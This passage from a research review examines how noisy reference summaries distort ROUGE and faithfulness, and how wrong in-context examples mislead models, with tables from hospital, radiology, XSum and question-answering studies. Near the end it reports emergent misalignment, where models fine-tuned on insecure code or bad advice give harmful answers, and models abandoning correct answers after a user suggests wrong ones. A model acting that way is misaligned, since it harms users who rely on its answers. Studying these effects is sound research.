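If there are no ties, a correlation of −0.27 means that ROUGE-L ordered roughly 37% of pairs of XSum systems the same way as the annotators' faithfulness ratings, compared with 77% on CNN/DailyMail. BERTScore and BLEURT compare meanings instead of exact words, but they also correlate negatively with faithfulness on XSum, so counting words too literally can't be the main problem. The references themselves are the more likely cause.

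Zhang and colleagues observe that these metrics agree most with human ratings on qualities the references have. XSum's references are fairly coherent and very unfaithful, and ROUGE-L tracks coherence there but not faithfulness. ROUGE-L's correlation with relevance is 0.30 on XSum and 0.72 on CNN/DailyMail, where the references scored higher for relevance.

The negative correlation on XSum is weak evidence on its own. With about 17 systems, the standard error is roughly 0.18, so the true correlation could be zero, though it is much less likely to be as high as the one on CNN/DailyMail. The systems are also not a random sample. The eight most coherent ones on XSum had all been given its references, either in the prompt or in fine-tuning, and all eight were less faithful than the three instruction-tuned models prompted without examples. Much of the negative correlation may therefore reflect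 the difference between systems that had been given the references and systems that had not.

Metrics that use the source do better on XSum, but they also have faults. Goyal and colleagues applied QAFactEval, which generates questions from a summary and looks for the answers in the article. On XSum, text-davinci-002 scored well above the fine-tuned models. On CNN articles it scored below them, although the researchers rarely found a factual error in its summaries. They noticed that such metrics tended to give lower scores to systems that reworded more. Some of these metrics also depend on references indirectly, because their developers trained them with dataset references as examples of correct summaries.

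### Scoring the same outputs against other references

If noisy references cause the negative correlation, better ones should remove it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with summaries they had commissioned from freelance writers, three for each of 50 XSum articles. Annotators had rated these summaries 0.93 for faithfulness. When the researchers recalculated ROUGE-L with them as the references, its correlation with faithfulness became, in their words, "much more positive". They plot the change but do not report its size.

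The model outputs and annotator ratings came from the same evaluation as before, so the change must come from the references or from the smaller set of articles. The new references differed in several ways. They were about 50 words long, roughly twice the length of XSum's, and each article had three. Their writers weren't imitating a news opening, so a model that had learned to do so no longer had an advantage. The writers also read the complete articles, including the opening sentence that XSum removes, so their summaries could contain facts missing from the version normally given to models. This last difference would tend to weaken the correlation, but the correlation still improved.

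The worked example isolates the effect of noise by using a clean reference in the same news style: "A cyclist has been injured in a crash with a van." The final column uses the source as the reference.

| Output | Noisy reference | Clean reference, same style | Source as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| News-style | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Invented | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

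The invented output scores higher than the news-style one with the noisy reference, but lower with the clean reference. Among outputs in the same style, whether overlap rises or falls with faithfulness therefore depends on whether the scoring references share the noise. Cleaning the references removes the reward for noise, but it doesn't make ROUGE a test of faithfulness. With the clean reference, three unsupported details lower the score by only 0.03, and the invented output still scores well above the plain one, which is entirely faithful.

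Scoring the outputs against the source ranks the faithful ones first, but for a poor reason. The news-style output scores 0.40 lower than the plain one only because it uses different words.

Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, used overlap of this kind to judge remedies for hallucination. They had six instruction-tuned models summarise eight abstracts on yeast biotechnology and compared each summary with its abstract on six metrics, including ROUGE. In some prompts they repeated one or two sentences of the abstract, chosen for importance or at random.

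| Prompt | Mean of the six metrics |
|---|---|
| "Summarise:" and the abstract | 0.545 |
| Two important sentences repeated | 0.632 |
| Two random sentences repeated | 0.680 |

Jaaouine and King conclude that prompt changes can affect hallucination, and recommend them as a practical way to reduce it. They acknowledge as a limitation that no person checked the summaries for errors. Copying would explain the scores just as well. The longest abstract was about 304 tokens and the models could write up to 300, so a model could have come close to a perfect score by reproducing the abstract. There is also no obvious reason why repeating random sentences should prevent more errors than repeating important ones, but repeating either could plausibly lead a model to copy more. Hallucination may really have fallen, but the scores can't distinguish that from less rewording.

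### How far the choice of reference moves a score

Scores also change when every available reference is good. In *References Matter*, Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025) used three datasets with several human summaries per document and scored each human summary against the others. On 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, the gap between the highest and lowest ROUGE-1 scores for the same article averaged about 35 points. Among the outputs of all the models they tested, the average gap was under 20. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the models' outputs were scored against a slightly different set of references, but human summaries of the same article clearly vary a great deal.

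Averaging over many articles evens out some of this variation, but not enough to make rankings stable. Casola and colleagues drew references at random 100 times and ranked the models after each draw. With one reference per document, pairs of ROUGE rankings agreed only weakly or moderately on two of the datasets, and some were negatively correlated. Rankings were much more stable on the third dataset, which limited summaries to 75 characters. On the CNN/DailyMail articles, the version of ROUGE that keeps the best match among several references needed 5 to 10 references to be as stable as BERTScore with one. XSum has one reference per article, and ROUGE remains the usual measure, appearing in 79% of the recent summarisation papers that Casola and colleagues surveyed.

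A difference of two or three points, such as GPT-4.1's gain, could therefore depend on whose summaries the dataset contains. This is less likely to explain differences of 15 or 20 points on XSum, because random variation between writers raises a model's score on some articles and lowers it on others. XSum's references nearly all have the same form, so a model that adopts this form scores higher on almost every article.

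### When the trade-off appears

Overlap and faithfulness can also rise together. On CNN/DailyMail, examples made base GPT-3's summaries far more faithful and almost certainly brought them closer to the references too. Overlap is more likely to rise while faithfulness falls when a model can already summarise faithfully, because the examples can do little to improve its faithfulness but their style can still increase overlap.

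Improving the model while keeping the examples fixed also has a different effect from adding examples. Ding and colleagues packed documents into training sequences so that fewer were cut in two, then compared models trained with the old and new methods, using the same five published examples in the prompt. The new method generally raised both ROUGE and faithfulness, except in one XSum comparison where the two methods performed about equally. A better model can find more of the right content in an article, which helps on both measures even when the references are noisy.

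For a capable model, the outcome depends on what the prompt examples have in common with the scoring references. Both usually come from one noisy dataset, so they share a style and the same kinds of unsupported facts, and this produces the largest conflict between overlap score and faithfulness. If the scoring references were clean but in the same style, the score could still rise while faithfulness fell, as in the worked example, where it rises from 0.46 for the plain output to 0.61 for the invented one. If the references were clean and also in a different style, the score might fall along with faithfulness, which would give some warning of the problem. That may be what happened with the freelance summaries.

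The date of the test articles probably matters too. *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?* (2023) reports that models fine-tuned on XSum hallucinate more on articles newer than their training data. It attributes this to references that name people and places absent from the source, which teach a model to rely on associations from the training set instead of the article. XSum's training and test articles come from the same years, so a guess about who holds an office has a fair chance of matching the test reference. The same guess about a newer article is more likely to be out of date. Guessing may therefore raise a model's overlap score more on a standard XSum test than it would on current news.

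## Does the model pick up the errors, or only the style?

Noisy prompt examples contain both a dataset's style and its unsupported facts, so comparing zero-shot with few-shot prompts can't show which of the two makes a model less faithful. On XSum, for example, the model might become less faithful partly because it rewords the source more heavily.

A better test uses the same examples twice, once unchanged and once with only the unsupported facts removed. In the invented story about the cyclist, the reference "A 34-year-old woman has been seriously injured in a crash in Cambridge" would become "A woman has been injured in a crash". The sentence keeps its form and loses the age, the severity and the city. A third prompt with no examples completes the test:

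- Total effect of the examples = errors with originals − errors with no examples
- Effect of the unsupported facts = errors with originals − errors with cleaned examples
- Effect of everything else = errors with cleaned examples − errors with no examples

If only the style of the examples affects the error rate, original and cleaned examples should produce equal error rates. If only their unsupported facts affect it, cleaned examples should produce no more errors than an empty prompt. Style and errors can't be fully separated, since routinely stating the victim's age is part of a newspaper's style as well as a source of errors.

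### A test with cleaned medical summaries

Hegselmann and colleagues ran this test on their Boston hospital notes. They randomly drew 100 pairs of sources and patient summaries, limited to sources of up to 4,000 characters and summaries of at least 600. Two sixth-year German medical students compared each summary with its source, first separately and then together to settle disagreements. They marked the smallest span that was wrong or unsupported and gave it one of 11 labels. General advice, such as taking medicines as prescribed, did not count as an error even if the source lacked it.

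The annotators found 286 errors, almost three per summary. Of these, 271 were unsupported facts and 15 contradicted the source. None conflicted with general medical knowledge. According to *Reverse Probing* (2026), a later study of the same data, the unsupported spans make up 7.33% of the summaries' tokens. Cleaning therefore left most of the text unchanged, as the test requires.

The researchers then made the cleaned copy by hand, replacing each marked span with a useful fact from the source where they could and deleting it otherwise. The cleaned summaries may therefore use the source more fully than the originals, which could itself make a model more faithful.

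GPT-4 received five random examples from the original set, five from the cleaned set, or none. Hegselmann and colleagues do not state whether the original and cleaned prompts used the same five cases. If the cases differed, that could explain some of the difference between the results. The researchers also fine-tuned two versions of an open model, Llama 2 70B, one on all 100 original summaries and the other on all 100 cleaned ones. Each of the five systems summarised the same 20 new cases. The annotators marked errors in these summaries too, in shuffled order to hide which system had written each one.

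### Errors per summary

| System | Errors in 20 summaries | Errors per summary (standard deviation) | Missing key facts per summary | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, five original examples | 14 | 0.70 (0.86) | 0.93 | 151 |
| GPT-4, five cleaned examples | 8 | 0.40 (0.75) | 0.97 | 159 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 9 | 0.45 (0.60) | 0.82 | 165 |
| Llama 2, 100 original examples | 52 | 2.60 (2.39) | 3.77 | 98 |
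| Llama 2, 100 cleaned examples | 31 | 1.55 (1.99) | 3.73 | 96 |

For GPT-4, the unsupported facts appear to have added 0.30 errors per summary, while everything else about the examples removed 0.05. We would expect this if the model picks up the errors and the style does no harm. However, the counts are very small. If the original and cleaned prompts were equally prone to error, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 would occur about 29% of the time. Hegselmann and colleagues call the difference "only marginal" in their results but present it in their abstract as similar to the effect on Llama.

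Neither Llama's difference nor GPT-4's is secure. In a test that treats each summary as one observation, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 14% of the time for Llama and 25% for GPT-4. Llama's result looks firmer if every error is treated as independent, because a split at least as uneven as 52 to 31 would then occur by chance about 3% of the time. But Llama's errors cluster, with some summaries containing many and others none. For the model trained on originals, the variance in errors per summary is 5.7, whereas independent errors would give a variance close to the mean of 2.60.

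All five systems summarised the same cases, so a case-by-case comparison would probably be more sensitive. The researchers released their annotations, so this should be possible. A larger sample would help more. With this much variation between GPT-4's summaries, an experiment would need roughly 110 cases per prompt, instead of 20, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.30.

The labels are also uncertain. In the models' summaries, the two annotators had independently found only 59% of the errors on their final list. A few different judgements could noticeably change a comparison between 14 errors and 8.

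The annotators marked the facts in each source that mattered to the patient and checked which ones each summary left out. Cleaning barely changed the number of missing facts or the length of the summaries, so the models didn't reduce their errors by writing less. Medical jargon increased, from 1.05 to 1.68 terms per summary for Llama and from 1.07 to 1.25 for GPT-4, possibly because the replacement facts came from doctors' notes.

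In a separate evaluation on the same 20 cases, the researchers gave GPT-4 five examples that they had cleaned and also corrected for typos and other flaws. The annotators rated the resulting summaries slightly more consistent with the source than GPT-4's zero-shot summaries, but slightly worse on relevance and plain language. The consistency result also suggests that examples in the doctors' style don't make GPT-4 less faithful if the examples' facts are supported.

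### Which errors changed

The next table gives the number of errors of each type in 20 summaries. The doctors' counts come from 100 summaries, so they are divided by five for comparison.

| Type of error | Doctors | Llama, original | Llama, cleaned | GPT-4, original | GPT-4, cleaned | GPT-4, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported condition | 10.4 | 16 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unsupported medication | 6.8 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
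| Unsupported time | 7.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsupported location | 5.8 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Unsupported procedure, number or name | 8.8 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Other unsupported wording | 15.4 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Contradiction of the source | 3.0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 57.2 | 52 | 31 | 14 | 8 | 9 |

After training on the originals, Llama made nearly as many errors as the doctors' summaries contained. Training on cleaned summaries led to 21 fewer errors, including 17 fewer unsupported conditions and medications. Contradictions didn't fall, which fits the idea that the original summaries had taught Llama to add facts. The fine-tuning experiment by Seethakantha and colleagues showed the same pattern in reverse, with unsupported conditions rising from 8 to 15.

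Llama still made 31 errors after training on summaries with no marked errors, so noisy references can't be the only cause. The experiment didn't include Llama without fine-tuning, so it can't show whether the original summaries made Llama worse or the cleaned ones made it better.

Hegselmann and colleagues illustrate the change with an invented hospital note, which was not one of the 20 test cases. The patient takes metformin for diabetes, and the note includes a suggestion to increase it after discharge but gives no dose. Llama trained on the original summaries generated an instruction to increase metformin to 1,000 mg twice a day. Llama trained on the cleaned summaries generated instructions to keep taking the usual medicines and to see a doctor about adjusting the diabetes treatment. Both versions also produced an incorrect instruction to continue antibiotics at home. GPT-4 gave no metformin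 dose with any of its three prompts.

GPT-4 didn't show the same tendency to copy particular types of error. Five average originals would contain about 14 errors, including three or four unsupported medications or times. GPT-4 added no unsupported medication or time in any of its 60 summaries. Most of its errors were in the catch-all wording category, with or without examples. Five examples may be too few for GPT-4 to pick up the doctors' habits, or it may be less prone than Llama to copy them.

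The error rates depend heavily on the annotators. Seethakantha and colleagues followed the same labeling protocol with a different team and counted 36 errors in the summaries GPT-5 wrote without examples. If they used the same 20 cases, as seems likely, that is 1.8 errors per summary, four times GPT-4's rate in the earlier study. Stricter annotators are a more plausible explanation than a newer model being that much worse. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies.

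### Overlap scores in the same study

Hegselmann and colleagues also computed ROUGE scores on 100 test cases from the full dataset and 100 from the subset with short sources and long summaries. The 20 annotated cases came from that subset. Both comparisons used uncleaned references as examples and for scoring.

| System | Full dataset: ROUGE-1 / 2 / L | Subset: ROUGE-1 / 2 / L |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 38.26 / 10.81 / 21.49 | 41.76 / 11.39 / 22.34 |
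| GPT-4, five examples | 38.80 / 10.78 / 21.98 | 43.07 / 12.91 / 23.91 |
| Llama 2 70B, 100 training examples | 40.58 / 14.31 / 26.19 | 41.82 / 13.63 / 24.83 |
| LED, tens of thousands of training examples | 43.82 / 17.33 / 29.89 | 46.21 / 17.38 / 28.87 |

On the full dataset, examples barely changed GPT-4's overlap with the references, so there is little sign of a trade-off between overlap and faithfulness. On the subset, examples raised all three overlap scores by 1.3 to 1.6 points. Length probably doesn't explain that gain, because GPT-4's summaries averaged 165 words without examples and 160 with them. On 20 cases from the same subset, five original examples raised its errors from 9 to 14. Both changes are in the expected directions but small. The researchers report no ROUGE scores for GPT-4 with cleaned examples, which would have shown how much the unsupported facts contributed to the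 overlap.

The pattern is clearer between models. LED, an older and much smaller model, learned from 80,140 pairs in the full dataset or 20,942 in the subset and had the highest ROUGE scores on both. The annotators gave the LED model trained on the subset a median of 3 out of 5 for consistency with the source, the same as the doctors' own summaries. GPT-4 did significantly better than LED on consistency and on the other four qualities they rated. LED had apparently learned to reproduce the faults in the doctors' summaries as well as their style.

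### Cleaning larger training sets

Most other cleaning experiments have changed a model's training data rather than its prompt. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* describes a model trained to rewrite unsupported sentences in hospital summaries. An automatic check classed 59% of the reference sentences as unsupported. Summarisers trained on the rewritten references were more faithful, informative and fluent than those trained on the originals, according to automatic measures and human raters. They also did better than summarisers trained on a filtered set, which suggests that rewriting can remove noise while losing less useful training material than filtering does.

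Simple filtering gives uneven results. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) tested removing training sentences, or whole examples, that named something absent from the source. The best version reduced the hallucination rate by 26.8% on CNN articles but by only 3.3% on XSum.

XSum may have improved so little because the filter left most of the noise in place. A similar filter in earlier work kept 66% of XSum's training pairs, but Maynez and colleagues' annotators found unsupported or misrepresented content in 76.9% of the dataset's references. Even if every pair that filter removed had been noisy, about two thirds of the rest would have been too. A filter based on names can't detect an unsupported word such as "seriously".

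Researchers have also cleaned data-to-text datasets. *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (2023) describes an automatic method for cleaning chart descriptions with a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

### Three things a model might copy

"Picking up the errors" could mean several things. Suppose a prompt contains the noisy reference about the 34-year-old woman in Cambridge, and the next article is about a man hurt in a fire. The model might copy:

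- **A particular statement.** It puts the fire in Cambridge, or makes the man 34.
- **A type of statement.** It gives the man an age because the example gave one, but chooses a different number.
- **A general licence to add.** It adds any plausible detail, such as the cause of the fire, although the example contained nothing of that kind.

Hegselmann and colleagues did not check whether the errors in the outputs also occurred in the examples, so their data can't show how often models copy particular statements. Llama's metformin dose could have come from one of its 100 training summaries or from its earlier training. Experiments that plant wrong answers in a prompt test this kind of copying more directly.

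The evidence is strongest for models picking up types of statement, at least from training data. Apart from Llama's unsupported conditions and medications, this evidence comes from models that write chest X-ray reports. Radiologists often compare an X-ray with the patient's earlier ones, but the datasets usually pair each report with only the current images. A model trained on these pairs learns to write that a condition has improved since an earlier examination, even though it receives no images from that examination. *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors* (Ramesh, 2022) proposed deleting or rewriting such comparisons before training.

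In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) found that 43.0% of the reports their model generated referred to earlier examinations. When they removed sentences with such references from the training reports and retrained the model from scratch, these hallucinations fell by 99.8%.

That figure probably overstates the improvement. The researchers used the same automatic labeler to choose which sentences to delete and to count the references that remained, so any wording it missed would have been neither deleted nor counted. A sample report from the cleaned model still describes part of the chest as "stable in appearance", which implies a comparison with an earlier image. Even so, a fall this large is hard to explain unless the model had learned this type of statement from its training reports.

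A later experiment seems to conflict with this. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) took a model already trained on ordinary reports and trained it further on 19,806 reports that GPT-4 had cleaned. The number of lines referring to earlier examinations barely fell, from 1.34 to 1.28 per report. They conclude that better data alone cannot solve the problem.

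But GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the references. By the researchers' count, the cleaned reports still contained 23,169 such lines, or 1.17 per report. A model that closely imitated these reports would have ended up near the observed rate, so the result isn't evidence against copying. It suggests that partial cleaning may achieve very little.

Training on pairs of reports, which made the cleaned version more probable and the original less probable, worked better. It reduced the lines containing comparisons to between 0.28 and 0.42 per report. It also lowered the model's BLEU scores, as would be expected if comparisons raised scores against the original references. One version trained this way scored 0.036 lower than the untreated model on BLEU-1 (the single-word version of BLEU) when the original reports were the references, but only 0.014 lower when cleaned reports were.

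These experiments offer some evidence against the idea that the models learn a general habit of adding unsupported statements, because removing one type of statement did not noticeably reduce other faults. Radiologists checked 33 cases and found clinically significant errors in 64% of the untreated model's reports, compared with 64%, 70% and 85% for the three versions trained on pairs. Quigley and colleagues' model also became slightly less accurate about diseases after they removed the comparisons. If the models had learned to invent freely from references to earlier examinations, removing those references should have improved the rest of the report. However, these error measures include omissions and misread images, so they could have hidden a modest fall in invented statements.

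In *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?*, by contrast, the models fine-tuned on XSum seemed to depend less on the source in general. XSum's references add many kinds of detail, whereas the radiology experiments targeted one recognisable kind. A model may learn a narrow habit from uniform noise and a broader one from varied noise, but none of these studies tested that directly. For a handful of examples in a prompt, GPT-4's 14 and 8 errors are too few to tell whether the examples made it more prone to errors in general or the difference was due to chance.

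## When do wrong examples mislead a model, and when do they not?

Two studies that planted errors in a prompt's examples seem to contradict each other. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that wrong labels hardly affected how well models classified text. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, found that wrong answers made models perform much worse when they had to write their own answers.

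### Wrong labels in classification

In a classification prompt, each example is a text followed by a label, such as a film review followed by "positive". Min and colleagues tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 datasets of classification or multiple-choice questions, though they ran the two largest models on only six datasets. Each prompt contained 16 examples, with either the correct labels or labels picked at random from the possible ones.

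Examples with correct labels usually raised scores well above those of a prompt with no examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones removed little of that gain. Scores fell by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

A random label is sometimes right, and with two possible labels it is right half the time. Min and colleagues also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. For three of the four combinations of model and task type that they describe, these prompts kept 92% to 100% of the benefit of correct examples. In the fourth, GPT-J (a six-billion-parameter model) lost nearly 10% on classification but still did better than with no examples.

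Other changes to the examples did more harm:

- Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences cost 3 to 16 points in most cases.
- Replacing the labels with random English words cost 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text, which is the usual method.
- Giving only the texts, or only the labels, was about as bad as giving no examples, or worse.

The examples apparently helped by showing the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the layout. The models had already learned in training which reviews are positive.

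One exception was a dataset of financial news, on which random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Min and colleagues also mention later work in which consistently reversed labels lowered scores substantially. Unlike random labels, reversed labels follow a rule that a model can learn from the examples.

### Wrong answers in generated text

Min and colleagues did not test text generation but guessed that correct answers in the examples might be unnecessary there too. Gao and colleagues tested text generation on six datasets. Two contain general-knowledge questions with no source passage (NQ and WebQ), two contain questions about a passage in the prompt (SQuAD and SciQ), and two contain English requests that the model must turn into code (GeoQuery and NL2Bash).

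The researchers replaced 20%, 40% or 60% of the answers in the pool from which they drew prompt examples. Irrelevant wrong answers came from a different task altogether. GPT-4 wrote the plausible ones, which were related to the question but false. The table gives the scores of Llama 2 7B with randomly selected examples:

| Dataset | Clean pool | 60% plausible wrong answers | 60% irrelevant wrong answers |
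|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.51 | 6.40 | 4.23 |
| WebQ | 20.37 | 13.50 | 4.83 |
| SQuAD | 56.50 | 42.03 | 26.20 |
| SciQ | 68.15 | 49.54 | 28.21 |
| GeoQuery | 27.97 | 26.25 | 14.10 |
| NL2Bash | 27.91 | 26.27 | 8.95 |

Irrelevant answers in the examples lowered every score by about half or more. Plausible wrong answers lowered scores by between a quarter and just over half on the question-answering datasets, but by only about 6% on the two code datasets. A wrong command in the right programming language still shows the model what form its output should take, and that may be most of what an example contributes.

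On SciQ, the damage from irrelevant answers was almost proportional to their share of the pool. The last column below shows the score we would expect if wrong examples were simply wasted, so that the clean score shrank in line with the share of correct ones:

| Wrong answers in the pool | Plausible | Irrelevant | Clean score × share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64.59 | 59.19 | 54.52 |
| 40% | 58.39 | 44.19 | 40.89 |
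| 60% | 49.54 | 28.21 | 27.26 |

With irrelevant answers, the model scored roughly as if it imitated one randomly chosen example each time. Plausible but wrong answers did much less harm. Even when they made up 90% of the pool, the average over the four question-answering datasets was 20.15, about half of the clean average, compared with 4.79 when 90% of the answers were irrelevant.

Gao and colleagues give an example in which Llama 2 copied the answer from the prompt example. The passage in the prompt example explains that cells form tissues and tissues form organs, and the question asks for the smallest unit of an organ. The new question asks for the smallest unit of all living things, and its passage states that the cell is the basic unit. The model answered "cells" when the example's answer was "cells", "tissues" when the researchers changed it to "tissues", and "Earth" when they changed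 it to "Earth". The last two answers contradict the new question's passage. The model may have copied the correct answer too, since both questions have the same answer.

Gao and colleagues scored every output against correct answers so, unlike on XSum, a lower score here does mean more wrong answers.

### How both results can hold

In classification, the model chooses from a short list of labels. Any label in the examples, right or wrong, shows an available option, and the model's training usually supplies the connection between text and label. When the model generates an answer without such a list, it has to infer from the examples what kind of content to produce and how closely to follow the source, so an example with a wrong answer is misleading evidence about both.

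Some of the contradiction also comes from comparing different kinds of error. A random label is still the right kind of answer, whereas Gao and colleagues' irrelevant answers belong to another task. Those are more like the random English words that Min and colleagues used as labels, which also hurt classification considerably. Plausible wrong answers are a fairer comparison for random labels. They did less damage than irrelevant answers, but the loss of 18.61 points on SciQ is still far more than the usual loss in classification.

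Noisy references fall between the two categories. Most of the text in a noisy reference is correct and of the right kind, so it should mislead less than a wholly false answer. But its faults are more regular than planted errors. If several examples each add an age or a place that the source lacks, the model has a consistent pattern to follow, as it does with reversed labels. None of the planted-error experiments described here included partial, regular faults like these, so we can't use their percentages to estimate how much a noisy reference should reduce faithfulness.

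### More examples, and more similar ones

Adding examples to a prompt normally improves text generation, but Gao and colleagues found that it stopped helping when the pool contained wrong answers. Prompts with eight examples then generally scored lower than prompts with two. The expected share of wrong examples is the same for both, but a longer prompt is more likely to contain at least one. If 20% of the pool is wrong, the chance that every example is correct is 64% with two random examples and 17% with eight.

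Whether extra noisy examples help or hurt may depend on how well the model does with no examples. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) varied the number of examples whose worked reasoning contained noise. It proposes that if one noisy example improves on zero-shot prompting, more will help further, though less than clean ones would, and that if the first makes the model worse, more will make it worse still. This hypothesis fits the news results for base GPT-3 on CNN/DailyMail and Instruct Davinci on XSum fairly well.

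Choosing examples that resemble the new input also normally helps, and this advantage shrank when the pool was noisy. The averages below cover Gao and colleagues' six datasets:

| Selection method | Clean pool | 60% plausible wrong answers | 60% irrelevant wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35.9 | 27.3 | 14.4 |
| Most similar to the input | 42.6 | 30.1 | 15.4 |

Gao and colleagues describe the advantage of similar examples as neutralised. That is about right when the answers are irrelevant, but when they are plausible, similar examples kept 2.8 points of their original 6.7-point lead. Most of the remaining lead comes from GeoQuery and WebQ.

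Similar questions often have similar answers, so copying from a similar example works well when its answer is correct and badly when it isn't. This can also make classification vulnerable. On two classification datasets, Gao and colleagues found that wrong labels barely hurt the 2.7-billion-parameter model GPT-Neo when they selected its examples at random. When they selected similar examples, its accuracy fell considerably. The harmlessness of wrong labels therefore depends partly on how the examples were chosen. (Gao and colleagues also propose a way of filtering out suspect examples, which belongs with the advice on choosing them.)

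*An Empirical Study of In-context Learning in LLMs for Machine Translation* (2024) found that noisy examples did more damage when they were close to the text to be translated. In the same study, the base model BLOOM-7B handled errors in the original sentences but did much worse when the errors were in the translations, which correspond to the references in a summarisation prompt.

Newer models can take in hundreds of examples. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) tested two Gemini 1.5 models and Llama 3.1 70B on prompts in which some examples had been given the outputs of others. Performance largely held up when less than 25% of the examples were noisy, but declined notably above that level. Translation into languages such as Bemba and Ewe suffered most, probably because the training data included little of these languages and the models depended more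 on the examples. The study includes XSum, but scores its summaries only by ROUGE-L. A swapped summary also describes the wrong article, which is a much cruder error than an added year or first name.

### Questions the model can otherwise answer

A wrong answer doesn't show that an example misled the model, which might have been wrong anyway. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, therefore first asked each general-knowledge question six times, in a prompt with three correct examples. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly every time and asked them again after three wrong examples, such as "helium" for the element with the symbol H.

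| Model | TriviaQA, three wrong examples | TriviaQA, one correct example | NQ, three wrong examples | NQ, one correct example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 15.9% | 4.0% | 23.5% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | 5.3% | 15.7% | 11.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.3% | 4.9% | 21.8% | 9.7% |

The percentages are the share of these questions that the model now got wrong. The prompts with one correct example also contained an instruction to be factual, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Still, wrong examples caused more errors for every model on both datasets, though the difference was under 4 points for Llama on NQ.

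Instructing the models to answer factually "regardless of any issues in the text" recovered about half of the answers Mistral lost to wrong examples, but only 9% to 21% of those Gemma and Llama lost.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked more closely at errors that follow a correct example. They gave the same three models one question with its correct answer before each test question. They varied the rest of the prompt with instructions to be accurate, requests in the style of different people, a story about a weak student containing some spelling mistakes, and ordinary requests for help. Between 3.7% and 13.9% of the previously correct answers became wrong. Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered the Arctic fox after a correct example about *To Kill a Mockingbird* and an instruction to be truthful.

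These results don't show that correct examples are harmful, because *HACK* used only questions that the models always got right with one prompt, and almost any other prompt was bound to produce some errors. Different prompts also caused errors on different questions, with an overlap of only 29% to 47% between any two kinds of prompt. *HACK* is most useful as a baseline for the errors that a change of prompt can cause. Some of the mistakes a model makes after wrong examples may come from that change, so a fair test needs a version with correct examples in the same layout.

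Bad examples might also affect answers on unrelated subjects, a possibility Afonin and colleagues examine in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*. Researchers first found this effect in fine-tuning, when a model trained on insecure code began to give harmful answers to general questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and tested them on 822 varied prompts. Answers were most harmful on prompts that the model, before fine-tuning, represented internally as similar to the training data. The correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. If noisy summaries worked the same way, they would mainly affect similar requests. But the finding comes from fine-tuning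 and may not hold for examples in a prompt. When Li and colleagues prompted a model to adopt a harmful persona, they found no such relation.

### Size and instruction tuning

Wrong examples do not reliably hurt larger models less. In Gao and colleagues' tests, when 60% of the example answers were plausible but wrong, OPT-1.3B lost 20% of its average score and OPT-6.7B lost 36%. The larger model still scored higher, at 14.95 against 10.42, but it had gained more from clean examples and lost more of that gain. Llama 2 13B lost 32% and Mistral 7B lost 24%.

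A model that is better at learning from examples may also be better at learning a wrong rule. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an earlier test in which the examples labelled favourable reviews "negative". Models of GPT-3's size could eventually adopt the reversed labels, but smaller ones couldn't. The size required varies, however. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), models with as few as 1.2 billion parameters learned reversed labels on one group of tasks. Small models may reverse a label more easily when they have learned its usual meaning less firmly.

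The evidence on instruction tuning is mixed. In the translation study, wrong examples harmed a fine-tuned version of BLOOM-7B less than the base model. Min and colleagues found that random labels lowered the score of MetaICL, a model with extra training on prompts with examples, by only 0.1 to 0.9 points. Yet five XSum examples reduced faithfulness more clearly in instruction-tuned models than in base models. One possible explanation is that further training makes a model less likely to adopt a wrong answer that conflicts with a familiar task, but the model still follows a summary style that looks legitimate.

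### Models from 2025 and 2026

Most experiments on newer models supply a wrong answer to the problem the model has to solve, rather than wrong answers in examples of other problems. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro this way, presenting the wrong answer either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own reply in earlier turns of the conversation.

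| Task | Average fall after the user suggested a wrong answer | Average fall after wrong replies in earlier turns |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning | 39% | 37% |
| Coding | 45% | 36% |

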